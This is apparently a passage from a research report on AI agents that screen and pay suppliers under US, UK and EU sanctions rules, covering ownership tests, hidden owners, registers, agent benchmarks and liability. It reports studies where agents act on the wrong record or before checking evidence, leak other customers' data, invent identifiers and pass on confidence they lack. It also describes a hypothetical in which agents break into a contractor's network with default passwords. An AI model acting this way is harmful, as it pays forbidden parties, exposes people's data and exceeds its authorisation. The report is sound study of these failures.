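The UK applies two tests, ownership and control, and a company that meets either is subject to the same restrictions as the listed person who owns or controls it. OFSI considers a company owned if a listed person holds more than 50 percent of its shares or voting rights, directly or indirectly. Control includes the right to appoint or remove most of the board, and any situation in which one could reasonably expect the listed person to get the company to do what they want.

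OFSI does not simply add up the stakes of different listed people, but its *UK Financial Sanctions FAQs* gives joint arrangements between the shareholders as an exception.

The EU also covers companies that a listed party controls. In July 2024 it moved its ownership test closer to the American one by lowering the threshold from "more than 50%" to "50% or more" and adding listed owners' stakes together (DLA Piper, 2024). The same company can therefore be covered under one of the three regimes but not another.

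| Structure | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| One listed person owns exactly 50% | Blocked | Covered, though the company may be able to rebut a presumption of control | Not owned; control needs checking |
| Two unconnected listed people own 30% each | Blocked | Covered | Not owned; control needs checking |
| A listed person owns 20% and can appoint most of the board | Not blocked; caution advised | Covered through control | Covered through control |

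In 2020, the EU sanctioned a Belarusian who owned 50 percent of the Lithuanian company EM System, and several Lithuanian banks froze the company's funds. Global Sanctions' *EU Court of Justice judgment on ownership and control* (2026) reports that, in March 2026, the Court held that a 50 percent stake creates a presumption of control, which the company can rebut. The same stake would be enough to block the company under US sanctions, but in the EU the answer may depend on evidence about how the company is run, which only the company may have.

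If the Ohio manufacturer's London branch approves a payment, the agent has to apply both the US and UK tests, and the payment is forbidden if it fails either one. A purchasing agent that has learned only the 50 Percent Rule would pay the company in the bottom row, although UK law treats that payment as if it were made to the listed person.

The UK may reduce these differences. OFSI's *Call for evidence on ownership and control in financial sanctions regulations* (2026) says the government is considering both aggregation and a threshold of "50% or more". Control would remain the harder question. *OFSI publishes insights from call for evidence on ownership and control* (O'Kane, 2026) summarises the 42 replies, which most often described trouble with the Russia sanctions and with trusts, politically connected people and companies linked to states. Firms also found it costly to assess control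 from limited information.

Cooper and Strain, in *Understanding the UK's ownership and control test*, point out that strict liability requires firms to reach a defensible conclusion about who owns or controls a company, even when someone has deliberately obscured the facts. EU authorities must meet a higher standard of evidence when they publish national lists of companies that sanctioned people own or control. According to Global Sanctions' *European Court of Justice judgment on national lists of entities* (2026), they need "objective and sufficiently solid" evidence, and a "link" with a listed person is not enough. Such a list can help an agent that finds a company on it, but the agent cannot treat a company's absence as clearance, because the authority may have lacked solid evidence.

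### The suspended affiliates rule for exports

The US has also tried to apply a 50 percent rule to exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an export control list called the Entity List. For years, its restrictions did not automatically extend to a listed company's subsidiaries. On 30 September 2025, BIS published its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to entities at least 50 percent owned by certain listed parties (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

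The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after trade talks between Presidents Trump and Xi. BIS then extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). During the suspension, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, exporters go back to asking whether the unlisted subsidiary is legally distinct from its listed parent. They must also check it for red flags, or signs that the sale may be unlawful.

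International Trade Insights (2025) explains that the suspended rule added Red Flag 29 to the export regulations. Under this provision, an exporter would need a licence if it knows that a party to the sale has an owner on the Entity List or the military end-user list but can't determine the size of the owner's stake. An agent following this instruction would have to report that the size is unknown rather than assume it is small.

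If BIS lets the suspension lapse, many subsidiaries will become restricted at once without any change to the lists. A screening system that rechecks customers only when new names appear would miss all of them. The agent needs to check both who owned the customer and which rules were in force on the day of the shipment.

### How owners stay out of sight

A company's owner can be hard to find for innocent reasons, such as an old register or a complicated merger. But people also hide their ownership on purpose, and Cooper and Strain mention layered companies, trusts, proxies and cross-border arrangements as ways of doing so.

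A nominee is someone who holds shares or acts as a director for another person. An agent that finds a nominee's name in a shareholder register and screens it will get a "no match" that is accurate for the nominee, but it won't have screened the person the nominee represents. Similarly, when a trust owns shares, the trustee legally holds them, and the beneficiaries may appear in no public document. If a chain of companies crosses several countries, the agent has to search several registers, each with its own language, fees and rules of access, and one closed register is enough to stop it from tracing the chain to the owner.

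Owners can also transfer shares to relatives shortly before a listing. Reuters reported in 2022 that the Russian businessman Andrey Melnichenko passed his interest in a large coal producer and a fertiliser company to his wife the day before the EU sanctioned him. The EU listed her too that June. Between the two listings, an agent that checked only the current beneficiaries would have found his wife, who was not yet listed.

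Under the 50 Percent Rule, a real transfer of shares to an unlisted relative can bring a company below the threshold, but a sham transfer does not. The UK test makes it easier to look past the recorded shareholder. OFSI gives the example of a listed person who uses a friend or family member to make transactions, and it applies the listed person's restrictions to that friend or relative. An agent therefore needs the history of the shareholdings and the dates of the listings. A large transfer to a spouse in the week of a listing is a good reason to ask what the spouse paid and who now controls the company.

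### Which ownership registers an agent can use

Several governments have built registers of beneficial owners to make this information easier to find. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) had been collecting ownership reports under a 2021 law, but in March 2025 it exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business in a US state still had to report, and they did not have to name American owners. The public could not search the database even before this change, so it was already of little use to a purchasing agent.

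In November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to registers of company owners because it interfered too much with the owners' privacy. A 2024 directive reopened the registers to people with a legitimate interest, including some who want to check a company before doing business with it. It gave member states until July 2026 to introduce the new rules. A company may therefore have to apply and explain its purpose before its agent can search the registers.

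The UK register remains free and open to everyone. It records "people with significant control", generally those who hold more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes or control it by other means. For years Companies House, which runs the register, published companies' filings without checking them. Global Witness, a campaign group, found in 2018 that about 4,000 of the recorded owners were under two years old. Companies House has since gained powers to query and reject filings, and in November 2025 it began requiring directors and owners to verify their identity. Verification establishes that the named person exists, but not that they are the real owner or the only one.

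Even an accurate register entry may not give an agent the exact shareholding it needs. The UK register records shareholdings in bands, one of which is more than 25 percent and up to 50 percent. A listed person in that band might own 26 percent of the company, or might own exactly 50 percent, which is enough to block the company under US law.

Ownership records may omit smaller owners. If three listed people each own 20 percent of a company, blocked parties own 60 percent of it, but each person falls below the 25 percent threshold. US banks' customer files have the same gap. *Distance from the Truth* (2026), a paper promoting one vendor's verification system, points out that the rules on identifying a customer's owners generally use a 25 percent threshold, which is a different test from OFAC's. A bank can follow those rules and still have no record of any of the three.

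Most recorded ownership chains in the UK are short. *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks* (2021) analysed about 8.1 million people and companies in the UK register and found that roughly 154,000 of them, or 2 percent, were in the middle of a chain, with an owner above and a company below. This low number may partly reflect what owners chose to report. The study also found 219 pairs of companies that directly held shares in each other. An agent that traces such a pair upwards one owner at a time could loop forever, but the marking procedure described earlier stops as soon as a pass adds nothing.

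### How easily people have obtained anonymous companies

A register depends on someone asking for the owner's identity. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients ask for it, and described the experiment in their 2014 book *Global Shell Games*. Posing as consultants who wanted to form a company, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. They varied the emails at random, so that some appeared to come from low-risk customers, while others suggested corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned the international identification rules or offered extra money for confidentiality.

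Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the US and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules made no clear difference, but offering them extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents.

The experiment is old, and many countries have tightened their rules since. The researchers also stopped before forming most of the companies, so some firms might have asked for documents later. But companies from that period still exist, and an agent that trusts their recorded owners relies on checks that nearly half of the firms that replied did not make.

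### What network analysis can recover

Leaked documents offer another way to find hidden owners. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists has combined five leaks, including the Panama and Pandora Papers, into a database of more than 814,000 offshore companies with their officers, addresses and agents. If the links among these records hold clues to who owns a company, software might be able to infer the owner even when the company's own record doesn't name one.

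*When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered* (Bingham, 2026) tested how well a method can identify a company's beneficial owner when the link between them is hidden. The test hid all 84,172 recorded links between companies and their beneficial owners. For each link, it gave the method the company, its true owner and a decoy owner with about as many other connections. The score is the share of links for which the method ranked the true owner higher, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

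| Owner's other recorded connections | Share of ownership links | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 0.500 |
| 1 | 38.7% | 0.559 |
| 2–3 | 35.1% | 0.665 |
| 4–7 | 4.1% | 0.748 |
| 41 or more | 0.2% | 0.955 |

The chance-level score in the top row is unavoidable because, once the ownership link is hidden, an owner with no other connections looks exactly like every other unconnected owner of the same type. Any method that uses only the pattern of connections must give them all the same score, so a larger model can't do better. Bingham confirmed this with a trained neural network, which also scored exactly 0.5. In the Pandora Papers, the scores stayed at chance even for owners with many connections, because those connections led to companies other than the ones they owned.

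Besides using the pattern of connections, an agent can read documents and search other sources by name, and the proof does not rule out identifying owners this way. But Bingham found that names added little in this data. Of the unconnected owners, 94.6 percent had a name that appeared nowhere else in the database. Matching names across the leaks gave trustworthy new information for at most 0.7 percent of the ownership links. Very common names nearly always had a match, but only because different people shared the name. A news report or court file could still identify an owner whom the leaks do not. Public ownership registers are less likely to help, since they mostly do not cover the offshore centres that dominate the data.

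The firms that help conceal owners are far easier to identify than the owners themselves. One percent of the intermediaries in the database account for 62.7 percent of the links between intermediaries and the companies they set up, and a single address connects about 37,000 entries. *Complex Systems of Secrecy* (2023), a study of oligarchs' offshore networks, suggests that sanctioning the wealth managers might work better than pursuing the oligarchs' holdings one by one. If a supplier uses such a firm, a purchasing agent has reason to ask for ownership documents. But using the firm is very weak evidence that any particular listed person owns the supplier, because thousands of unrelated companies use the same firm.

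### What agents have and have not shown

No published test appears to measure how accurately language models or AI agents trace company ownership for sanctions purposes, though researchers have tested related tasks. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tests whether models can tell if customers are the people named on UK and EU lists, but it leaves out companies. In *AMLBench*, Fu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) had agents follow illicit funds between blockchain accounts, starting from limited clues. In the largest case, models with about equally precise answers differed substantially in how many transfers they kept. Similarly, an agent tracing ownership could report only correct owners and still miss the branch that leads to a listed person.

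*Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (Capozzi and Helbing, 2026) describes the closest test, in which an agent based on GPT-4o mini used tools to search a network of companies, people and events. The network was built from seven years of Swiss commercial notices, about seven million records. On 60 questions with verified answers, the agent scored 0.83 out of 1 for correctness, against 0.26 for the best system that retrieved passages of text without using the network. The questions covered matters such as addresses, dissolutions and who held which position. None of the results measures whether the agent could add up shareholdings through a chain of companies.

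A language model built the network by extracting people and companies from the text of the notices. When the researchers checked 120 notices by hand, they found that it had extracted 96 percent of the people but only 48 percent of the links between a person or company and its role. An agent that missed half the shareholdings when tracing ownership would usually underestimate the blocked share, because a missed link looks the same as one that does not exist. In one conversation, the researchers' agent also mistook a company in liquidation for a separate company and carried the error into its next answer.

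GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Researchers could measure this fairly easily by inventing companies and their shareholders, giving an agent only some of the ownership records, and checking whether it correctly answers "blocked", "not blocked" or "unresolved". Without the "unresolved" option, the test would reward an agent for guessing about owners it could not find.

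## How an agent turns an unresolved identity into an action

When a matcher can't tell whether two records describe the same company, it can return a middling score, and an ownership check can end in "unresolved". But to make a payment, the agent must put one account number in the tool call, and the bank's software processes it the same way whether the agent was certain or guessing. When software did only the matching, a member of staff usually decided what to do about a doubtful score. An agent that also makes payments has to choose the party and judge whether it has checked enough before it sends the money.

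*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) describes cases in which an agent uses the right tool on the wrong target. For example, an agent told to email Alex about a launch emails the wrong Alex. A test that checks only whether the agent chose the right tool and filled in the fields properly would count this as a success.

### One order and two suppliers

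Suppose a production manager at the Ohio manufacturer tells the purchasing agent to order 200 bearings from Karsova and pay the deposit. The manager means Karsova Bearings Ltd, a Turkish company that has supplied the manufacturer for years. The supplier database also contains Karsova Bearing Trading, a Dubai company that recently sent a quote. No list names the Dubai company, but a listed businessman owns all of it, so US law forbids paying it. The agent searches the database for "Karsova" and gets this result:

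```
results: [Karsova Bearing Trading, Dubai, account ...9302]
total_matches: 2
```

The agent may act on the first record it finds. It was looking for a supplier called Karsova, and once it has found one, nothing requires it to open the second record.

The manufacturer requires a screening result before each payment. The agent finds a clean one on file, but it is for the Turkish company. If the agent accepts that result as clearance for the Dubai account, it applies evidence about one company to another, as with the accountant's birth date in the earlier example.

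A more careful agent notices that the screening result has a Turkish address and guesses that the Dubai company is the Turkish firm's sales office. It searches the web for the Turkish firm's exports to the Gulf and finds a magazine article about them. The article is accurate, but it would exist whether or not the two companies were connected. If the agent thought its guess was 60 percent likely before reading the article, it should still think so afterwards.

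In *Constraining the Commit Boundary*, Beránek (2026) uses the term "apparent verification" for cases where a mistaken idea about identity shapes an agent's search and the agent then reads whatever fits the search as confirmation. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, and Beránek does not claim that repeated searching always goes wrong this way. Claude Opus 4.7 did something similar when it searched for anything belonging to a fictional company and found a real company. The entity resolution loop that Papadakis and colleagues propose could have the same problem, because each result guides the next search. More searching helps only if a wrong guess could produce a different result from a correct one. The Dubai company's shareholder register would be a good place to look, since it should show whether the Turkish firm owns the company.

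Finally, the purchasing agent passes the job to a second agent that makes payments:

```
{"payee": "Karsova", "account": "...9302", "screening": "clear"}
```

The message omits the first agent's doubt about the sales office. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that an agent can send the same message whether it chose confidently or found two options nearly tied. The receiving agent may trust the message because it is complete and correctly formatted. In their small experiments, every model tested was less overconfident when it also received a signal of the sender's uncertainty.

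A confidence value alone may not be enough. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, a 2026 survey, warns that a transfer can preserve the value but lose the information about what it refers to. If the message contained only "confidence: 0.7", the payment agent could not tell whether this described the spelling of the name, the ownership or the price.

### How often agents act on the record they see

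In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents take the first record. They wrote 16 instructions, such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and gave each agent a search tool and an action it could not undo. In the important cases, two records fitted the description equally well, so acting on either one was a guess. The researchers varied only what the search showed.

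| What the search showed | 36 earlier agents acted | Three newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| One record, and only one existed | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two records, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two records, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

Many of the earlier agents acted even though they had the information they needed. Most could report the count correctly when the researchers asked separately. Agents that opened the second record rarely went on to act, while those that did not open it acted about three quarters of the time.

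The user's words could make an agent more likely to act on an unresolved identity. The researchers looked at 18 earlier agents that acted reliably when only one record existed. When the search reported a count of two, these agents acted 65 percent of the time, rising to 78 percent if the user added that there was only one such record. A manager who writes "Karsova, our only bearing supplier" might have the same effect.

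The newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) did much better. When the search reported a count of two, they always opened the second record and never acted after opening it. But when a second record existed and nothing indicated it, they acted about as often as when there was only one.

No improvement in the model can fully solve this. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every lookup returns the same results whether one record exists or two, then for any agent

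```
P(acts before asking | two records) = P(acts before asking | one record)
```

An agent's behaviour can depend only on what it has read, and here it reads the same thing in both cases, so a more cautious prompt lowers both probabilities equally. If the manufacturer's database shows only the first Karsova, the agent has to ask about every supplier, even those with unique names, to avoid guessing.

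To see how common such tools are, the researchers had a language model examine the source code of 418 lookup tools. Excluding tools built for benchmarks, about two in five of those that limit their results gave no sign that more records existed. Nearly all of these return at least ten records, so they would show both Karsovas, but they could still omit the right record for a common name, as the OpenSanctions search service can.

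The same researchers also tested agents in simulated customer service for a shop. To each of 87 tasks, they added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person making the request. When the lookup returned the second customer first, 13 earlier agents changed that customer's records or used that customer's payment method in 23 percent of conversations. Two of the newest models did so in about 20 percent.

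A lookup that listed both customers reduced these errors from about 12 percent to 5 percent, averaged over both orders of the records. However, agents then often read both accounts to tell them apart, and they revealed some of the other customer's details in 39 percent of conversations. A lookup that withheld both accounts until the customer gave a matching street address prevented both problems, which its design guaranteed if customers were truthful. Agents completed as many tasks with it as when only one customer had the name. A registration number could serve the same purpose as the street address for suppliers.

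Suresh Babu and Indukuri gave five models 60 office tasks involving emails, calendars, documents and customer records. The models always chose the right tool, but under four ordinary setups they acted on the wrong target in 24 to 26 percent of runs. These rates overstate the problem, because the researchers required the models to act and some tasks had no right answer. The error rate was 20 percent when two people or objects shared a name but the records showed which one the user meant, and zero on tasks with several similar customer accounts. When the researchers allowed the models not to act, the errors disappeared, but the share of tasks completed fell from about 74 percent to 32 percent or less.

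An agent may do something it should not even when it knows exactly whom it is dealing with. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) reports a joint test by the Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes. In one scenario, a pushy customer asks about a delayed laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must keep private. In Singapore's runs, two of the three agents handled the order itself perfectly but broke at least one data-handling rule in every run.

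### Whether the evidence belongs to the right party

Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents would act when they could not know which record was right. In other cases the evidence an agent needs is available, and *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents collect it. Its benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases in six areas, including healthcare, customer service, and legal and financial work. The researchers ran five models, each in two harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools).

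SafeActBench requires evidence to be about the exact entity the agent acts on. Suppose an agent has to refund charge C2 and reads the amount, $49.99, from charge C1. Even if C2 was also for $49.99, the benchmark counts the refund as unsupported, because the agent never established C2's amount. By the same rule, a clean screening result for the Turkish Karsova cannot support a payment to the Dubai one.

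In 86 static cases, the agent only judges whether to allow, block or postpone a proposed action. In 131 other cases, it must find the evidence and carry out one correct action, which takes six or seven specific lookups on average. The table shows each model in the harness associated with its family. The last two columns count only the runs in which the agent tried to act.

| Model and harness | Static judgement correct | Single action correct | Acted before evidence was complete | Correct once evidence was complete |
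|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.7% | 60.3% | 38.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 96.5% | 52.7% | 45.8% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 96.5% | 61.1% | 38.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 91.9% | 58.8% | 37.3% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 97.7% | 32.1% | 66.9% | 97.7% |

Claude Opus 5 got every action right once it had all the evidence, so nearly all its failures came from acting too soon. Across the ten configurations, the rate of acting early ranged from 37 to 67 percent. An agent like this would probably pay the right supplier if it finished checking first.

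The gap between judging and acting is partly a result of how the researchers measured it. The static cases differed from the action cases and gave the agent both the evidence and a proposed action. To control for the difference in cases, the researchers gave three configurations of DeepSeek and GLM models the same 100 cases in both forms. The agents judged 95 to 99 percent of the cases correctly but acted correctly in only 28 to 52 percent. In another test, agents had to find the evidence themselves but received a proposed action in both forms, and the gap for Claude Code and Codex shrank to about 5 percentage points. This suggests that agents have more trouble when they must also work out the action, as a purchasing agent usually must.

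An agent that acts early by skipping a lookup may still refund the right charge, and a company that pays an innocent supplier without screening it has not breached sanctions by doing so. The 38.8 percent therefore shows how often the agent would have been relying on luck to act on the right party, not how often it would make an unlawful payment.

The researchers also removed one decisive record from each of 43 cases and reran three of the configurations. The agents still acted in 47 to 53 percent of runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they had queried the tool that should have supplied the record, though the logs do not prove that they noticed it was missing before they acted. Telling the agents that missing evidence does not imply safety made little difference. With the DeepSeek model, for instance, the agent acted in 21 cases instead of 23.

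A false assurance had a larger effect, and unexpectedly made the DeepSeek agent less likely to act. When the requester said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, the agent acted in only 6 of the 43 cases. The agents seem to have responded more to a claim that conflicted with their records than to a gap in the records. A sanctions search that finds nothing creates no such conflict.

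SafeActBench contains no sanctions lists, and its people and companies are fictional. In several of its published examples, the lookup returns one record marked "unique", so the agent does not have to choose between two parties named Karsova. The results show how agents handle evidence they can obtain, and agents could do worse when the available records are not enough to identify the other party.

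### Whether agents ask for help

An agent that cannot identify a supplier from its records can ask the manager. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for users who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 percent, while no other agent asked in more than 5 percent. Agents asked more often on tasks that involved taking an action.

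Of the 609 questions the models asked, 53 percent were about something the user had already said, and only 24 percent were about something the user had left out. On action tasks, 20 questions were about a missing requirement, and the agent then met that requirement in 14 cases.

Agents may also recognise that information is missing and act anyway. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" and gave models the option to ask about it. Some responses acknowledged that the task was missing but still chose an action.

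Giving an agent good answers to its questions may do little to prevent violations. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that giving agents the information they requested would raise their success rate by about 15 percentage points when the goal was underspecified and by 8 when the context was. Most of the estimated benefit came from completing more tasks, and violations of constraints fell much less. A ban on paying certain parties is a constraint of this kind.

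Zhao and colleagues found that asking a question helps only if the answer distinguishes the records. In their shop test, the two newest models made 14 changes to the wrong account after raising doubts about it. Ten of these followed an answer that could not distinguish the customers, and none followed an answer that could. If the purchasing agent asks "Which Karsova?" and the manager replies "the bearings company", the agent still can't identify the right company. It should ask whether the manager means the Turkish company or the Dubai one.

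An agent that learns from its own failures may adopt a rule that discourages questions. In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), an agent failed a task because it tried to email "Sergei Kuznetsov" and "Viktor Kuznetsov" by name instead of by address. It then wrote itself a guideline to choose among several matching contacts by exact name, same city or most recent contact, record the choice, and ask the user only if the match is still ambiguous. In the Ohio case, an agent choosing by most recent contact would select the Dubai company, which had just sent a quote.

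### When the agent gets the identifier wrong

An agent can identify the right supplier and still enter the wrong account number. In one SafeActBench case, GPT-5.6 Sol had to submit a bibliography whose identifier was "cites_filtered_v3". It read that identifier and collected all the required evidence, but submitted "cset_filtered_61" instead. The simulated system rejected the action, but a bank's system might accept a wrong account number if it belonged to a real account.

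Two studies measured how accurately models copy text that has no meaning to guide them. In *When Copying Is Hard* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small model, copied about 69 percent of long random strings exactly. A method that restricts the model to copying from the source raised this to 91 percent. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026), models copied lists of numbers into computer code. On average, they reproduced 63 percent of the numbers in lists of 100 and 7 percent in lists of 500, and no run copied a list of 300 or more numbers without error.

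An account number is far shorter than these strings and lists, so a current model would rarely miscopy one. The risk is greater if an agent retypes hundreds of them into a payment file. International bank account numbers contain check digits that catch most copying errors, but check digits can't detect a valid number that belongs to somebody else.

Models sometimes invent identifiers they lack. In *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (2026), a Llama model had to supply a job number to download a file, and in 25 calls it made up the number 12345. The software that carries a tool call can also change it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 47,828 commands from real Claude Code sessions. Claude Code's command-line tool altered 12 percent of the commands that contained code, special character sequences or long text.

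Such changes mostly affect characters that account numbers do not contain, so the 12 percent figure is weak evidence about payments. But the study shows how an investigation can mistake software faults for model errors. A judge given only the record of each session attributed 95 percent of the failures to the model, although the software had caused more than half. A company investigating a payment to the wrong account would need to compare the call the model wrote with the one the bank received.

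### No test yet with a sanctions list

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an agent will pay, buy from or ship to another party when it is unsure whether that party is under sanctions. The closest experiments each test only part of this question.

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* uses real sanctions lists, but its models only decide whether to dismiss alerts and don't make payments. The researchers registered their plan in advance and later found that an error in how they had built the test had reversed their conclusion about safety. Future tests of this kind will therefore need careful checking before anyone relies on them.

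*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests whether agents break EU law when they receive harmless-looking requests. Its 600 cases cover six areas of law, but none has several steps, so an agent cannot lose track of an identity between steps. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) follows agents through whole tasks, but it tests whether social pressure, rather than mistaken identity, makes them break rules.

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, studied a situation closer to the Dubai supplier's case. They tested five leading models on office tasks in which the tools returned ordinary business data but not the facts that determined whether an action was allowed. An agent could therefore break a rule while doing something that the user had requested and that looked reasonable. The rules were company policies, but a supplier record that omits an owner on a sanctions list would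 create the same problem.

### Comparing agents with human staff

Human staff also make mistakes. A Lloyds reviewer thought the UK had lifted its sanctions on a customer, and a clerk with 40 invoices to pay might pick the first Karsova in the database. An agent could open both records, try several spellings and search company registers in three countries for every invoice, which would take a clerk far too long.

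Some evidence supports this optimistic view. Smith and colleagues found that the best language models compared records more accurately overall than an older matcher. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the newest models opened a second record whenever the search reported one, which a busy clerk might not do. However, the agents in SafeActBench often acted before collecting the evidence they needed, even though they had access to it. The ability to check more sources reduces breaches only if the agent checks them before it pays.

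None of these three studies gave human staff the same tasks. Lin and colleagues asked pairs of people to judge whether the evidence in 120 SafeActBench cases supported an action, and the two people judging each case agreed 96 percent of the time. But they were given the evidence, so their agreement does not show how often a clerk would skip a lookup. Models were also good at judging the evidence once they had it.

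Researchers could compare purchasing staff with agents by giving both the same orders, supplier records and screening tools. Some suppliers would be listed parties with respelled names, some would be innocent namesakes, and some would have hidden owners. In other cases, the records would contain too little information to identify the supplier, and the right response would be to ask. The researchers would count forbidden payments, refusals of innocent suppliers and unnecessary questions, as well as the time and money each group spent. A third group, in which staff review the cases an agent flags, would show whether the combination works better than either alone. The staff should have their normal workload, since people who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully.

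Such a test would have to be large. If staff missed 5 percent of listed parties and agents missed 3 percent, each group would need about 1,500 cases with a listed party for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. In the earlier example, where 1 counterparty in 100,000 is listed, each group would have to screen about 150 million counterparties in ordinary business to get that many cases. Researchers would therefore have to plant listed parties among the test cases, as supervisors do when they test banks' software.

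A lower error rate would not guarantee fewer breaches. If agents miss half as many listed parties per payment but make ten times as many payments to similar suppliers, breaches rise fivefold. Agents' errors may also be less varied than those of staff, since two clerks may make different mistakes with the same supplier record. Thousands of companies could use the same model and lookup tool, so if one agent misreads a record, many others could make the same mistake.

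## Who is liable when nobody intended the breach

If the Ohio manufacturer pays a listed party, it has broken US sanctions law whether a clerk or an AI agent chose the account. OFAC can impose a civil penalty without showing that anyone knew the supplier's identity or was careless in checking it. What people at the company knew affects the size of the penalty and determines whether anyone has also committed a crime.

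### Civil penalties and criminal offences

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). OFAC's *Penalties and Findings of Violation* explains that the same section of the act provides for both civil and criminal penalties. A criminal conviction, which carries up to 20 years in prison, requires proof that the person acted wilfully, which broadly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. A civil penalty does not require this proof. A purchasing manager who honestly believed that Karsova was unlisted has committed no crime, but the company can still owe a civil penalty.

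Mondaq's *OFAC Enforcement Update* describes how IMG Academy, a US school known for athletics, agreed in February 2026 to pay $1.72 million over enrolment payments. According to the National Law Review, OFAC repeated that liability does not depend on intent and emphasised that paying through unlisted third parties does not reduce it. However, OFAC also found that the school had knowingly taken part in transactions with sanctioned people, and counted this against it.

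The UK adopted strict civil liability later. Until June 2022, OFSI could fine a company only if the company knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaching financial sanctions. For breaches since 15 June 2022, OFSI needs to show only that the breach probably happened. It fined Bank of Scotland on this basis over the customer whose name was misspelled. The criminal offences still require knowledge or reasonable cause to suspect.

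EU law is more lenient about honest mistakes. Its regulation freezing assets over the war in Ukraine protects people from liability if they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were infringing it. A 2024 directive requires member states to make intentional sanctions breaches a crime. For trade in military goods and dual-use goods (civilian products with military applications), the directive also covers breaches committed through serious negligence.

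OFAC defends penalties as a deterrent. A company that pays for its mistakes regardless of fault has a reason to buy any check that costs less than the penalties it prevents. Under strict liability, OFAC also does not have to prove what an AI agent "believed", a question on which Anthropic revised its own conclusions within two months. The main objection is that strict liability can punish a company that took every reasonable precaution. It also encourages companies to turn away innocent people whose names resemble listed ones. OFAC can soften the rule by closing a case with a warning letter or taking no action.

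### One mistake under several laws

The table shows how different laws treat a company whose agent mistook one party for another, if nobody at the company noticed.

| Law | State of mind required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US and UK sanctions, civil | None | Liable |
| US sanctions, criminal | Wilfulness | Not guilty |
| UK sanctions, criminal | Knowledge or reasonable cause to suspect | Depends on the warning signs |
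| EU 2024 directive, criminal | Intent, or serious negligence for some goods | Usually not guilty |
| US exports to a party on the Entity List, civil | None | Liable |
| US exports for certain weapons or military uses | Knowledge, including awareness of a high probability | Depends on the warning signs |
| UK computer misuse, criminal | Knowledge that the access is unauthorised | Not guilty |

Export control law contains both kinds of rule. If the manufacturer ships a controlled pump to a company on the Entity List without a licence, the Commerce Department can impose a civil penalty even if the agent failed to match the name. But some controls on exports for weapons programmes and military use apply only if the exporter knows of the forbidden use. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of that use. Officials can infer this awareness from a person's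 conscious disregard of known facts or deliberate avoidance of the truth, so a company cannot protect itself by telling its agent not to look for signs of a forbidden use.

Computer misuse laws prohibit unauthorised access. Suppose a security firm's agent is authorised to test the Turkish Karsova's network but enters the Dubai company's network instead. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act, the firm's staff are guilty only if they knew the access was unauthorised. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access without authorisation, so an honest mistake about whose network it was would be a strong defence.

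*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a harder, hypothetical case. A householder accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up their internet connection. A group of agents does this partly by using default passwords to connect through a defence contractor's network, and three months later the FBI arrives. The householder approved a faster connection and knew nothing about the contractor. One of the agents may have had all the relevant facts, but it cannot be prosecuted.

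When a law requires knowledge, a court must decide whose knowledge counts. Courts normally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, but an AI agent is not an employee, and they have not settled whether the company also knows what the agent "knows". In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal looked to the knowledge of the programmer who had written a trading program. That program always gave the same output for the same input, so its programmer could foresee what it would do, but nobody writes a language model's decisions in advance in this way.

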